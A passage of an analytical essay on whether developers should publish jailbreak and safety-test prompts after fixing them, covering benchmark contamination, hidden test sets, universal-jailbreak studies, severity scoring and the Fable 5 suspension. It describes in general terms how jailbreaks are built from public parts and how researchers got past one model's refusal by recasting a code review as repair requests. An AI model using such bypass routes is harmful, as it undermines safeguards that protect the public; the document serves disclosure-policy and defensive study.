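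Among the older models, Claude Haiku 3 also failed most often around the published wording, although Aithos Foundation believes that it can't have seen the prompt. The foundation suggests instead that the prompt's length, structure and framing happen to be especially good at provoking the behaviour. This is plausible because researchers tend to publish prompts that work. The same explanation could apply to Qwen 3, which failed about as often on rewordings of similar length as on the original. If it were reacting to memorised text, it should have failed at a noticeably different rate on the exact wording.

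LLaMA 3.3 fits the exposure theory a little better, because it failed most often on the published prompt. But this compares one prompt with averages over groups of 50, and the model may have failed just as often on some individual rewordings. The much shorter versions may also be easier tests, because they may have lost some of the pressure that makes the scenario tempting.

Henselmans and Libert (2026) are more cautious in *Published Safety Prompts May Create Evaluation Blind Spots*, a version of the study for the forum LessWrong. They call the cause "an open question" and point out that the result is the opposite of what one would expect if developers had trained their models to refuse the scenario. The result therefore does not support their own argument for secrecy, that publication lets developers optimise their models against the tests.

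Researchers could settle the question by training two copies of a model, one with the published material and one without, and comparing their failure rates. They should also test the prompt separately from the transcripts in which GPT-4 makes the trade. A model might learn the bad behaviour from the transcripts, in which case publishing prompts without outputs would avoid the problem.

### Evidence from safety tests

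Little direct evidence shows that contamination has inflated safety scores. The largest gap between results on public and new prompts is in *Evaluating the Robustness of Large Language Model Safety Guardrails Against Adversarial Attacks*, where Qwen3Guard ranked first of nine classifiers on the public prompts and fifth on the new ones. All nine did worse on the new prompts.

However, the sets also differed in their share of harmless prompts, which made up at least 500 of the 1,300 public prompts but only ten of the 145 new ones. A filter that let everything through would have scored at least 38% on the public set and only 7% on the new one, a gap of more than 30 points without any contamination. The different mix of prompts can't explain most of Qwen3Guard's drop, because Qwen3Guard also caught roughly nine in ten of the harmful public prompts. The new prompts' different style might explain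 it, and the researchers accept that they can't prove contamination.

*GuardNet* (2026), which introduces a competing filter, reports that a widely used detector got a perfect score on a test set that overlapped with public data. The paper treats this as evidence of memorisation, though an easy test could also produce a perfect score. The paper's own "previously unseen" test used requests from JailbreakBench, which have been public since 2024.

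Prompts in published safety tests may be easy to recognize as harmful. *Intent Laundering* (2026) finds that safety datasets rely on overtly harmful language that rarely appears in real attacks. Even if the tests were kept secret, a model could learn to refuse such language from other examples, then do well on the tests and badly on prompts that hide the harm.

Some models may have learned to refuse anything that looks like a jailbreak. *MLCommons Jailbreak Benchmark v1.0* (Maple, Yucel and colleagues, 2026) tested eight open-weight models on the same harmful requests in plain form and then disguised with known jailbreak techniques. The average share of unsafe replies rose from 11.08% to 18.65%, but it fell in three of the larger models. Maple and colleagues list several possible reasons for the fall, including real robustness and errors by the judging system. Another is that the models reacted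 to the disguise rather than the request. A model that did this would also refuse harmless requests in the same form.

### Stronger evidence from coding

Developers have better evidence from coding tests. SWE-bench Verified is a set of 500 programming tasks taken from real repairs to open-source software. OpenAI stopped reporting scores on it in February because of an audit, which it describes in *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026).

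OpenAI had GPT-5 question versions of GPT-5.2, Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Flash about each task for up to 15 turns. For some tasks, all three models could reproduce the original fix or exact details of the task description. Gemini once did so from the task's ID alone. GPT-5.2 had also solved 31 tasks that OpenAI considered almost impossible. On one of them, its written reasoning drew on release notes for a later version of the software.

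In the audit, OpenAI's reviewers also found serious flaws in 59.4% of 138 tasks that one of the company's models had often failed. Most of the flawed tasks had automatic checks that rejected correct answers or required features that were not in the description. These flaws make contamination worse, because a model that has memorized the original fix can meet requirements that no one could work out from the task.

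The audit is good evidence of exposure, but it doesn't measure how many points the exposure added. *On The Fragility of Benchmark Contamination Detection in Reasoning Models* (2025) measures this, though for mathematics and science questions. It compares two copies of a small model, one trained on 15,000 clean examples and the other on 10,000 clean examples plus three repetitions of six complete tests. The contaminated copy averaged 53.3% on those tests and the clean copy averaged 42.5%.

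These results may not apply directly to safety tests. To pass a coding test from memory, a model has to reproduce a particular answer. The correct response to most safety tests is a refusal, so the model only has to recognise the prompt. Training on published tests may therefore invalidate safety tests more easily than coding tests.

Contamination seems to matter less when the aim is to rank models. *Contamination Inflates Scores but Rarely Reorders Large Language Model Leaderboards* (2026) compared 47 public models on the original and paraphrased versions of 3,691 ability-test questions, and no model's rank changed by more than three places. This is somewhat reassuring for a buyer choosing between models, but a deployer checking whether a fix works needs the bypass rate itself.

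### Hidden sets, new prompts and marker strings

MLCommons' safety benchmark, AILuminate, deals with contamination by giving developers one set of prompts to practise on and hiding another. Ghosh, Luger and colleagues (2025), in *AILUMINATE*, introduced the first full version, which covers 12 kinds of hazard. MLCommons' *Technical Users* lists four forms of the test, with these sizes for each language:

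| Test | Prompts | Judge of the replies | Publishable result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Demo | 1,200, openly licensed | Open-source classifier | No |
| Offline practice | 12,000 | Open-source classifier | No |
| Online practice | 12,000 | MLCommons' private evaluator | No |
| Official | 12,000, confidential | MLCommons' private evaluator | Yes |

According to MLCommons' *Robust Assessment Standard*, suppliers wrote more than twice as many prompts as the benchmark needed, and MLCommons then split them into practice and official sets. The two sets should be similar in difficulty if the split was random.

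MLCommons' *AILuminate Messaging Guidelines* prohibit publishing unofficial results, so a developer can't advertise a score on prompts it has trained on. But the rule keeps outsiders from comparing a model's practice and official scores, and a gap between them would be the clearest sign that the developer had tuned the model to the practice prompts. MLCommons could publish this gap for each model without revealing any hidden prompts.

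The official set may not be fully hidden. The technical page describes the demo prompts as a sample of the official test, while MLCommons' release announcement describes them as part of the practice set. If the technical page is right, a tenth of the official prompts are public. Even a small leak could affect who gets the top grade, which requires fewer than 0.1% unsafe replies, or about 12 in 12,000.

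Testing a hosted model also means sending the prompts to the developer's servers and trusting the developer not to keep them. In August 2026 Google announced a trial of a technical safeguard, a sealed computing environment in which Google can't see the test prompts and the tester can't see the model's weights (Isaac, Messing and Lum, 2026, *Piloting the world's first double-blind AI evaluations*). The trial, whose partners include MLCommons, so far covers one model from the Gemini Flash Lite line and runs on Google's own cloud.

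Test prompts need replacing even if they are kept secret. MLCommons (2026) cites an independent assessment of 26 AI benchmarks in which the median score for longevity was 5 out of 100. AILuminate scored 75, but MLCommons expects it to degrade too. It plans to measure how well prompts distinguish between models, retire those that no longer do so well, and draw replacements from a reserve. After the prompts change, a model could score better because it is safer or because the test is easier, so testers would need to run some old and new prompts side by side. The retired prompts would be good candidates for publication. Vidgen and colleagues had already considered releasing test prompts after a delay, for example six months.

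A replacement test can also be faulty. OpenAI recommended SWE-bench Pro to replace SWE-bench Verified, partly because it had found less contamination in SWE-bench Pro. OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* estimates that about 30% of SWE-bench Pro's tasks are broken and withdraws the recommendation.

Testers can also generate new variants each time. FAR.AI's *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* describes a toolkit that splits known jailbreaks into building blocks and recombines them automatically. FAR.AI's researchers ran several hundred thousand of the resulting prompts. A developer can't train a model on prompts that don't exist yet, but it can train the model on the building blocks, which is, up to a point, what a safety fix should do. A good result would show that the model resists new combinations of known techniques, but not that it would resist a new technique.

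The easiest precaution is a marker string, a unique sequence of characters that testers put in each file of a test set. Developers can search their training data for the string and remove any document that contains it. OpenAI recommends strict use of such strings, as well as password protection for published tests. But the string protects a test only if developers look for it, and anyone who copies a prompt into an article can leave the string out. The insider-trading dataset carried one, so models are less likely to have trained on the dataset itself, but they could still have trained on copies of the prompt.

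Filters that search for copied text have a similar weakness. Angulo and colleagues cite an experiment in which reworded test items got past such filters and, when used as training data, raised a fairly small model's scores to GPT-4's level. Marker strings are also unsuitable for prompts that a developer ought to train on, so they make most sense for test cases that a publisher wants to reserve for measurement.

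### What a gap between public and private scores means

Suppose a tester writes 400 conversations that try to make the reading club's assistant reveal the ending of a novel. The tester divides them at random into two sets of 200, publishes one and keeps the other private. After the supplier's next fix, the assistant fails 2 public cases (1%) and 24 private ones (12%).

The gap is 11 percentage points. Its standard error is √(0.01 × 0.99/200 + 0.12 × 0.88/200), or about 2.4 points, which gives a 95% interval of roughly 6 to 16. This formula can be unreliable when failures are rare, but a method better suited to small counts gives almost the same interval. The calculation also assumes the cases are independent. If each set contained 20 basic tricks with ten variations of each, and results for the same trick had a correlation of 0.2, the interval would widen to about 3 to 19.

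Either way, chance is a poor explanation for the gap. The private score is the better estimate for cases the supplier hasn't seen, and the public score is far too low. Because the cases were divided at random, the private ones are also unlikely to have been much harder. If the tester had written the two sets separately, it would need to compare their difficulty by running both on a model trained on neither.

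But the gap doesn't show how the public cases influenced the assistant. The supplier may have trained on them openly as part of the fix, collected them by accident with other web pages, or chosen the version that scored best on them. None of these is necessarily dishonest, and only an account of the training could show which happened.

The gap also doesn't show that the fix failed. If the old assistant failed 60% of the cases in each set, the fix has cut the failure rate on unseen cases by four-fifths, a large improvement. If the old assistant failed 12% of each set, the fix has probably made little difference beyond the published cases.

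A small gap between failure rates on the published and private cases would not prove that the published test was uncontaminated by training. With failure rates of 1% and 2%, the interval for the gap would run from about −1 to 3 points, so the comparison could easily miss a modest effect. The private cases might also have leaked.

### Tests kept only for regression

Supporters of publication can reply that training on published prompts matters little for a test that only checks whether an old failure has returned. A pass proves little if the developer has trained on the prompts, but a failure still shows a problem, which may be more serious if the model has had the chance to learn the answer. The public self-harm prompts on which GPT-5.1 did worse than GPT-5 were useful for this reason, even though OpenAI could have trained on them.

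MLCommons similarly recommends AILuminate for checking whether further training has weakened a model's safeguards. Companies often do such training to suit their own product, and can cause this damage by accident. Running the same practice prompts before and after the training can reveal it, whether or not the original developer has seen the prompts.

The reply doesn't hold if the developer has only blocked the published wording. The old failure could then return while every public case still passed. A few private variants would guard against this with little effort. If a failure came back at its old rate of 60%, five independent private variants, run once each, would all miss it only about 1% of the time.

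## How much do published prompts help attackers after a fix?

A regression test is a record of something that once worked, and attackers can read a public one as easily as testers can. Suppose the reading club's supplier repairs its assistant and publishes the 20 conversations that used to reveal the murderer. Somebody who enjoys spoiling novels could then:

- send the conversations to the repaired assistant, in case one still works;
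- try them on another company's assistant;
- keep them for a later version in which the flaw returns;
- run them on an old copy of an open-weight model;
- rewrite them until something works again.

A good fix blocks most of the published conversations and makes them harder to rewrite into working attacks. It doesn't protect other companies' assistants or old copies of the model.

### The repaired model

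After a fix, publishing the prompts mostly increases the number of people who try them on the repaired model. If the fix leaves a bypass rate of 1% and 500 people each try one published prompt once, about five will succeed. But the developer of a hosted model knows the exact wording and can flag any account that sends it, so copying a published prompt makes an attacker easier to detect.

A fast fix also limits what an attacker can gain. *An Example Safety Case for Safeguards Against Misuse* (2025), a sample argument that a developer's safeguards are adequate, assumes the developer trains its model against newly found jailbreaks every 24 hours. A would-be weapon maker who found a universal jailbreak might get only a few useful answers before it stopped working, because they would spend the rest of the day on other parts of the project. Someone who first read the prompt after the fix would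 get even less.

This holds only if the fix also covers close variants. In the test proposed there, the developer writes many variations of the jailbreak and gives each one to a different tester. A developer could run this test before publishing a prompt, and delay publication if the testers easily bypassed the fix.

### Old jailbreaks on new and rival models

0DIN, Mozilla's bounty programme, runs its whole catalogue of known jailbreaks against each new model as soon as it comes out. Hall (2026) reports in *One Jailbreak Made Headlines. We Already Had 11* that 11 of them worked on Claude Fable 5 on its first day. In the same kind of test, 130 had worked on Claude Opus 4.7 and 91 on Opus 4.8. Hall expects the figure for Fable 5 to rise, because Anthropic suspended the model before 0DIN had finished.

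These counts are 0DIN's own and come from a post that also advertises its testing product. Hall doesn't give the size of the catalogue, so readers can't calculate what share of the jailbreaks succeeded. Hall also doesn't say how many times 0DIN ran each jailbreak or how severe the eleven were.

0DIN does publish its general method for scoring severity. 0DIN's *Jailbreak Evaluation Framework (JEF)* gives each jailbreak a score out of ten:

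score = 10 × (0.25*V* + 0.15*M* + 0.3*R* + 0.3*F*)

Here *V* is the share of tested developers with vulnerable models, *M* is the share of tested models that are vulnerable, *R* is the share of test subjects on which the jailbreak works, and *F* is the average quality of the harmful answers. The test subjects include copyrighted text, illegal drugs, a nerve agent and anthrax.

One developer's fix may lower the formula's score only slightly. Suppose a jailbreak works on all 31 models from five developers, and one developer repairs its six models. *V* falls from 1 to 0.8 and *M* from 1 to about 0.81, so the score drops by only about 0.8 points. The formula has no term for how widely known the jailbreak is. 0DIN won't pay for a jailbreak that works only on Grok, Mistral or Cohere's Command R, because it considers those models too willing to break their own rules. A published prompt gives attackers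 little help if the model would often have complied without it.

Hall's count is good evidence that old jailbreaks can survive into a new model, but not that publishing them helped attackers, since most of 0DIN's public records leave out the prompts. Hall also doesn't say whether Anthropic had ever tried to fix the eleven jailbreaks on an earlier model.

There is more direct evidence that the same prompt can work on different companies' models. The CERT Coordination Center found that two jailbreaks worked on many developers' services with almost exactly the same wording. SecurityWeek's *ChatGPT, DeepSeek Vulnerable to AI Jailbreaks* reports that soon after DeepSeek released its R1 model, the security firm Kela found it was open to jailbreaks that OpenAI had already patched in ChatGPT. Alibaba's Qwen 2.5-VL had similar weaknesses.

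So a fix at one company can leave a well-known method working at another. Researchers demonstrated this, but an attacker would have needed only the same public material. This is a strong reason to delay publication until other developers have had a fair chance to test their models, but not to delay it further.

### Building new jailbreaks from public parts

Barton-Cooper and Gleave's claim about universal jailbreaks in two of four leading models comes from a FAR.AI study whose researchers included Gleave. In *AI Security Leaderboard*, Timm, Struppek and colleagues (2026) assembled 67 building blocks, mostly by adapting ideas from papers, code repositories and online communities. They made 1,000 random combinations, and one experienced tester chose another 500.

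The researchers tried the combinations on requests about five kinds of threat: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear, explosive, and cyber. They first tested each combination on eight requests per area. If it worked on at least half the requests in an area, they tested it on 24 new ones there, and if it worked on half of those, they tested it on the area's full set of 72. Timm and colleagues called a combination universal if it worked on at least 75% of the full set in one area, a looser standard than working across many kinds of prohibited request.

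| Model | Universal jailbreaks among 1,000 random combinations | Among 500 chosen by the expert | Estimated cost of finding one at random |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grok 4.5 | 63 | 385 | $58 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 18 | 231 | $278 |
| Claude Fable 5 | 0 | 0 | Over $14,000 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 0 | 0 | Over $14,000 |

The costs are for an attacker who already has FAR.AI's toolkit. The automatic judges missed nearly a quarter of the responses that human reviewers counted as successful jailbreaks, so the attacks may have succeeded more often than reported. But the researchers didn't check whether the harmful answers were correct, and some may have been useless.

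Supporters of publication can cite *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* to argue that one more prompt makes little difference. It reports that anyone could find the building blocks for some of the successful attacks in about 15 minutes of searching, and that anyone with the toolkit could then break Grok 4.5 for the price of a dinner.

However, 77% of the expert's combinations of the same parts were universal jailbreaks for Grok 4.5, compared with about 6% of the random combinations. The parts are public, but fewer people know which ones to combine, and a published set of successful test cases would reveal some of that knowledge.

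This saving matters most for the best-defended models. A working prompt for Grok 4.5 would save an attacker with the toolkit about $58, while one for Claude Fable 5 could save thousands. The prompt may no longer work after a fix, but an attacker could still use it to decide where to begin a very large search. The reply that the techniques are already public is therefore least convincing for models with the strongest safeguards.

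Timm and colleagues expected exact copies of public prompts to work less well because developers patch the ones that circulate widely. So they took ideas from public sources and wrote new versions. In *Adversarial poetry and the efficacy of AI guardrails*, the security company F5 reports that models resisted public collections of attacks substantially better than new variations on them. A published prompt probably helps attackers who can adapt it more than those who can only paste it.

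Attackers also have a reason to keep old material, because a new version can be fixed in one subject and still be vulnerable in others. The expert's combinations included ten universal jailbreaks for biology on Grok 4.3 and none on Grok 4.5, but in the other four areas Grok 4.5 was about as vulnerable as Grok 4.3 or more so. These results don't show a repaired flaw returning.

Timm and colleagues also tested Claude Opus 4.8, the model on which Hall counted 91 working jailbreaks, and found no universal jailbreaks. Both results can be right, because 0DIN also accepts jailbreaks for less dangerous material, such as copyrighted text, and Hall's count may include many that work only on a narrow range of requests. The figure of 91 is almost certainly not the number of ways to get weapons advice from Opus 4.8.

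### Why researchers withhold prompts made from known techniques

FAR.AI released the results without the prompts. A public chart of the most helpful building blocks identifies them only by number. Before publication, the researchers gave an unredacted version to leading AI companies, and they offer it on request to governments, AI safety institutes, developers and established security researchers.

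Barton-Cooper made a similar choice about a universal jailbreak he found in 2025. Although every technique in it was already public, he regards the finished template as the main danger because a user could insert any harmful request into it without understanding how it works.

*ADVERSA* (2026), a study of how safeguards weaken over long conversations, also names only general, well-documented strategies and withholds the exact wording. The stated reason is that a precise template could help attackers without a matching benefit to research. The author didn't notify the developers either, reasoning that the weakness was already known. These two decisions are hard to defend together, because if the wording is dangerous enough to withhold, the companies whose models responded to it should have it.

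By contrast, Piet, Chow and colleagues (2025), in *JailbreaksOverTime*, released 3,900 timestamped jailbreaks from 2023 because they judged that the benefits for defenders clearly outweighed the risk of documenting known methods. The prompts came largely from sites where users had already shared them, so withholding the collection would have protected very little.

In the same study, a detector trained on the first month of data missed 0.2% of jailbreaks at first and 5.5% nine months later, as public jailbreaks changed. When the researchers retrained it every week on its own labels, it missed about 0.3% over the period, with one false alarm in every 1,000 harmless requests. Public jailbreaks seem to have changed slowly enough for defenders to keep up, at least in 2023.

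The data are a limited guide to attackers' behaviour because Piet and colleagues estimated the popularity of many prompts from votes on a website and assumed that attackers weren't designing prompts to defeat the detector. A developer that publishes its test cases can probably handle casual copying if it retrains often, but will find this harder if it issues only a single fix.

### Old copies of open-weight models

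A published prompt could keep working for years against an open-weight model that nobody has updated. Maple and colleagues count this as a reason for extra caution.

An attacker with a copy of the weights often doesn't need a published prompt. *Red-Teaming & Evaluation*, FAR.AI's summary of its research, points to a growing body of evidence that people can easily get around open-weight models' safeguards, for instance by further training. A published prompt mainly helps attackers who lack the skill or equipment to do this and can't find a copy that someone else has already altered.

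*A StrongREJECT for Empty Jailbreaks* (2024) argued that jailbreak prompts are dangerous mainly when used on hosted models, because the freely available models without safeguards were less capable. That argument has weakened as open models have improved. For example, Timm and colleagues used a jailbroken copy of DeepSeek-V4-Pro to draft technical weapons requests and sample answers for their tests. When attackers can already get what they want from an open model, a jailbreak prompt for a hosted model helps them less, even though the total danger is greater.

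### What software patches give away

When a vendor publishes a patch for ordinary software, an attacker can compare the old and new versions, find the lines that changed and work out how to exploit the old one. Anthropic notes that attackers can sometimes build exploits from a patch or a public report, and gives this as a reason for blocking Fable 5 from generating exploits automatically. Withholding a working exploit therefore gives users some time to install the patch, but it doesn't keep the flaw secret.

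AI tools are probably shortening that time. Cloud Security Alliance's *The "AI Vulnerability Storm"* warns that AI helps attackers create exploits faster. It adds that AI speeds up patches too, but that defenders still carry the heavier burden because patching has built-in limits.

In *Does Information Security Attack Frequency Increase with Vulnerability Disclosure?*, Arora, Nandkumar and Telang (2006) found that public, patched flaws attracted more attacks on average than secret flaws or public flaws without a patch. Attacks jumped and then gradually declined after a vendor patched a previously unknown flaw, but patching a flaw that was already public reduced attacks. This fits the idea that a patch can alert attackers to a flaw they didn't know about. The study doesn't show how much a published exploit adds to attacks once the patch is out.

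A fix to a hosted model reveals much less than a software patch does, because attackers can't see the model's weights, filters or training data. They can learn that an old prompt no longer works by sending it and getting a refusal, but only if they already have the prompt. Publishing the test cases may therefore give attackers more new information than publishing an exploit for patched software would.

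This reasoning has two weaknesses. A developer's public notice often describes the technique in general terms, and a skilled reader may be able to work out the rest. More importantly, a software exploit still works on every computer whose owner hasn't installed the patch, whereas a hosted model's old version usually disappears for everyone at once, so the extra detail in the prompts usually describes a model that attackers can no longer use. Most of the remaining danger comes from other developers' models and from new variants.

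Companies that deploy a hosted model also gain less from disclosure than companies that can install a patch. Anthropic cites the security community's long-held view that disclosing vulnerabilities responsibly helps defenders more than attackers, because defenders learn what to repair. A deployer can't repair a hosted model, but it still benefits from the prompts because it can test its own product, add a filter or change supplier.

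In *A Model for When Disclosure Helps Security*, Swire (2004) compares how much a disclosure helps attackers with how much it helps defenders. He argues that secrecy works best against a first attack and works badly when attackers can try many times, learn from each attempt and tell others. For example, a hidden pit may catch the first soldier who walks over it, but the soldiers behind will go around it.

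Most jailbreaks resemble the repeated attack because an attacker can easily try again. By Swire's reasoning, secrecy should protect a chatbot only weakly, and FAR.AI's $58 estimate for Grok 4.5 supports this. This reasoning is less reassuring for biological weapons. An attacker may need thousands of failed prompts to get one useful answer, but society can't simply learn from the resulting attack and do better next time.

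### Anthropic's severity scale

Developers can use Anthropic's draft Cyber Jailbreak Severity scale, published in July 2026, to estimate what publishing a prompt would change. Its four measures are capability gain, breadth, ease of weaponization and discoverability. Anthropic judges capability gain against the tools attackers already have.

The developer adds the four scores and converts the total into one of five levels, from CJS-0 (informational) to CJS-4 (critical). Each level should be several times more serious than the one below.

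Publishing a full prompt can raise discoverability from zero to the maximum. It doesn't affect ease of weaponization, because Anthropic scores that axis as if the attacker already had the technique. If a jailbreak's capability gain is zero, scoring stops and it stays at CJS-0, however many people know about it.

Mitchell (2026), in *Anthropic widens Fable 5 safeguards & rates jailbreaks*, gives Anthropic's examples of both extremes of the CJS scale: a publicly shared prompt that disables safeguards across many kinds of attack rates CJS-4, while help with a standard web attack found in common tutorials rates CJS-0.

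Log4Shell shows why the date matters. A jailbroken model that finds the flaw today behaves as it would have in December 2021, but scanners can now find it too, so the capability gain and the overall score have both fallen to zero.

Frontier Model Forum's *Managing Advanced Cyber Risks in Frontier AI Frameworks* (2026) makes the same point about cyber capabilities generally, because a capability that is advanced today may become routine defensive practice later. A developer that withholds a cyber test case should therefore rescore it every few months. If the capability gain has fallen to zero, the danger of the output no longer justifies withholding the test case.

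The developer should also consider rivals' models. If a rival's model gives the same dangerous help only when jailbroken, and the published prompt works on it, then publication makes attackers more capable even though the developer's own model now refuses. If the rival's model already gives that help to anyone who asks, the prompt adds nothing to what attackers can do.

### Evidence of actual misuse

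None of the evidence here traces an attack to a prompt published after a fix. Besides the reports about Boko Haram, Barton-Cooper and Gleave mention jailbreak use by Russian cybercriminals, but they don't connect it to published test cases either. Anthropic's *Frontier Red Team* describes an analysis that sorted 13,873 observations of malicious activity by the attackers' behaviour, which can't show where an attacker learned a particular prompt.

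This absence of evidence is only mildly reassuring. To trace an attack to a published prompt, an investigator would need the attacker's prompts, the date of publication and some reason to think the attacker hadn't found the technique elsewhere. Few people outside the developer could get the attacker's prompts, and the developer has little reason to publish a case that began with its own disclosure.

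An experiment could be more informative than waiting for a real incident. A developer could give one group of testers the full prompts from a jailbreak it has fixed and another group only a public summary, then compare how long each takes to find a new bypass on the fixed model and on rival models. If both groups were equally fast, the argument for withholding the prompts would be much weaker. If the group with the full prompts was much faster, the developer could cite that result instead of general warnings about misuse.

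### What to publish for each kind of harm

Until somebody runs such experiments, the type of harm is the best guide. Maple and colleagues used a version of this approach for their jailbreak benchmark. They considered the worst realistic outcome of each release and treated every decision as irreversible, because nobody can take back a published result. For each hazard, they asked how severe and widespread the harm could be, whether anyone could undo it, whether the content had a lawful use, and whether attackers lacked information or physical materials.

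For indiscriminate weapons, which received some of the strictest treatment, Maple and colleagues expect never to publish anything more detailed than results for the whole category, averaged across models. Child sexual exploitation content has no lawful purpose, but child-safety experts advised them that results for individual models would help organisations that respond to abuse. They plan to release those results once they can report margins of error. Keeping prompts secret is therefore compatible with publishing more detailed results.

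They withheld the exact prompts for every hazard, including defamation and intellectual property. That makes sense for a benchmark that they want to reuse, but it's too strict for a repaired flaw whose test cases will serve mainly as regression tests. The evidence supports something closer to this:

| Kind of harm | What a developer could reasonably publish after a fix |
|---|---|
| Biological, chemical, radiological or nuclear weapons | A summary with the severity, the bypass rates before and after, and the time to fix |
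| Child sexual exploitation | The same summary, with results for each model |
| Cyberattacks beyond what existing tools can do | A summary at first, then redacted prompts once other developers have fixed their models |
| Cyber tasks that existing tools already do | Full prompts |
| Self-harm and eating disorders | Full prompts in most cases, with dangerous methods removed from the replies |
| Copyright, defamation or the ending of a novel | Full prompts, and usually the replies |

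Redacted prompts are the hardest of these to get right. If the developer removes only the harmful request, attackers may be able to use the rest as a template for other requests. If the developer removes the technique, testers can't run the remaining prompt. Redaction works best when the dangerous part is a specific detail, such as the name of an unpatched program, and the rest of the conversation is ordinary.

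Prompts from self-harm tests should be shared more openly than the seriousness of the subject might suggest. The person in danger is often the user, who may say something much like the test conversation without having read it. Deployers can protect that person better if they have the prompts. The same reasoning doesn't extend to the model's replies, because details of methods could harm a reader directly.

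The table doesn't work for universal jailbreaks if the developer looks only at the subject of the test. A prompt that gets a model to recite a copyrighted book may also get weapons advice after a user changes one line. This is why 0DIN's score includes the share of subjects on which a jailbreak works. Before publishing even a harmless-looking test case in full, a developer should try the same technique on the most dangerous subjects, using its repaired model and any rival models whose owners permit the test. If the technique works in any of these tests, the developer should treat the prompt as a weapons case and publish only the summary.

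## Can outsiders check a fix without publication?

If a developer publishes only a summary of a jailbreak, deployers have to rely on someone else to check the fix. In 2026, outside testers examined the safeguards of Claude Fable 5, GPT-5.5 and GPT-5.6 without releasing their prompts. The testers had much better access than any deployer, but very little of what they learned about the fixes became public.

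### Claude Fable 5

Anthropic released Fable 5 on June 9, 2026. On the evening of June 11, Amazon called US officials about a report by its researchers, who had got past the model's safeguards, according to Axios' *How Amazon and the White House ended Anthropic's Fable*. At least five other companies also called senior officials that evening or the next morning. It isn't clear why Amazon was testing the model, though a Politico source claimed the government had asked Amazon for feedback, according to Financial Express' *How an Amazon warning likely triggered US crackdown on Anthropic’s AI model*.

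On June 12, US officials spent hours trying to persuade Anthropic to withdraw Fable 5. They then imposed export controls that barred all foreign nationals from using it, including those on Anthropic's staff, and Anthropic shut it off for everyone that night. Anthropic complained in its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* that the government's letter gave no details of the security concern and that the government had offered only verbal evidence of a jailbreak.

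The controls ended on June 30, after Anthropic had trained the new classifier, and access began to return on July 1. Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick wrote that the government had worked with the company to "analyze and approve Fable 5" (quoted in Gold, 2026, *White House lifts export control on Anthropic*).

Few people are known to have read Amazon's report. Officials received it, and Anthropic reviewed a report it believed was the same one. Anthropic also sent it for review to Katie Moussouris, a bug bounty pioneer who objects to non-disclosure agreements (Fortune, 2026). Moussouris described the report in *The Fable 5 Export Controls Harm US Cyber Defense*, a post on the website of her company, Luta Security, and wrote that she appeared to be the only outside expert who had read it. Other security professionals, who had not seen the evidence, joined her in signing an open letter against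 the controls. Amazon does not appear to have published the report since.

Moussouris's post is therefore the most detailed public account of the tests. Amazon's researchers took open-source code with known flaws and new code with flaws they had planted. They asked Fable 5, Mythos and Opus to review the code for security problems, and Fable 5 refused. They then made an ordinary request to repair the code and, in several manual steps, turned the output into scripts that test whether the repairs work. Moussouris considers this normal defensive work and denies that it was a bypass.

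Anthropic's accounts differ from Moussouris's in ways that would matter to a tester. On June 12, the company described the flaws as minor and previously known. Whether a flaw was already known matters because a model can't have learned about a newly planted one from its training data, so finding it takes more skill than recognising a famous one. On June 30, Anthropic wrote that in one case the model had produced code showing how to exploit a flaw, whereas Moussouris mentions only scripts for testing repairs. They may mean the same script, because one way to check a repair is to try to trigger the flaw. Anyone with the report could probably settle both points quickly.

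Officials read the report very differently. Axios's sources said it showed access to parts of the more powerful Mythos model that threatened national security. Anthropic found that eight other models could reproduce the exploit demonstration, which is good evidence against this, but outsiders can't repeat the comparison without the prompts. Financial Express, citing Semafor, also reports that the government suspected a group linked to China had already used the same method. Outsiders can't judge this claim either. The basis for the suspicion is unclear, and Anthropic disputed it.

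### Whether Anthropic's fix was a fix

Before Anthropic announced the new classifier, Moussouris wrote that the behaviour "cannot meaningfully be fixed". She argued that the prompts worked because they were defensive requests, so any filter that stops them will also stop people who want to repair their own code and check the repair. Although Anthropic's figure of over 99% seems to refute her, the company admits that the new classifier also blocks more legitimate requests, as she predicted.

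Moussouris was right if the classifier works by blocking most requests to repair insecure code, and wrong if it can usually tell the Amazon researchers' procedure from an ordinary repair. The 99% figure is compatible with either, and Anthropic gave no number for how many ordinary repair requests the classifier blocks.

Outsiders can check whether a fix blocks harmless requests without seeing any attack. *Fable 5 Safety-Classifier False-Positive Measurement*, a self-published study, put harmless multiple-choice questions on academic subjects to Fable 5 and measured how many the classifier blocked, with Claude Opus 4.8 as a control. Its rates apply only to the time of the test, because Anthropic can retune the classifier without changing the model. A software company could run a similar test on a few hundred of its own past repairs, then repeat it after every announced change. Anthropic notifies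 users when the classifier blocks a request, so blocks are easy to count.

Outsiders could also try a rough version of the attack test. Anthropic had described the technique in general terms on June 12, before it had a fix, though by that night no outsider could use the model. Moussouris then gave more detail. A competent tester could now find open-source code with known flaws and ask the model to repair it, but would have to guess at the manual steps that followed. If the tester got further than one would expect from Anthropic's figure, Anthropic could reply that the tester had used a different technique.

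### What CAISI and Amazon confirmed

CAISI tested both the old and the new safeguards, which is the comparison needed to judge a fix. Anthropic said that CAISI's researchers "agree that they are extraordinarily strong", but "they" refers to both sets of safeguards, including the ones that Amazon's researchers had just bypassed. The statement therefore doesn't indicate how much the new classifier improved the safeguards. Anthropic gave no bypass rate from CAISI's tests and did not describe CAISI's prompts.

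CAISI may not have been free to publish more. The Center for AI Safety's newsletter *AISN #75* mentions reports that, days after the June 2 executive order, officials told CAISI to stop publishing its evaluations of AI models. CAISI is independent of Anthropic, but it belongs to the Commerce Department, which lifted the controls and would have been embarrassed if the fix had proved poor.

Amazon has more complicated interests. Jacobs reports in *Anthropic's Fable 5 shutdown ends with tougher safeguards and federal approval* that Amazon has invested $13 billion in Anthropic and may invest another $20 billion. It also sells access to Fable 5 through Bedrock, its cloud service for AI models. Because Amazon stood to lose money when the government shut the model down, its original report is more credible and its praise of the repaired model deserves less weight.

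That praise came from Amy Herzog, chief information security officer of Amazon's cloud division, AWS (Herzog, in *Safely Releasing Frontier Models to Customers*). According to AWS, its AI Red Team worked with Anthropic to improve the protections, and the repaired model does not give adversaries "significant new security capabilities". So Amazon found the flaw, helped repair it and then vouched for the result. Its researchers were best placed to rerun the original prompts, but Herzog does not say whether anyone did, and she gives no bypass rate.

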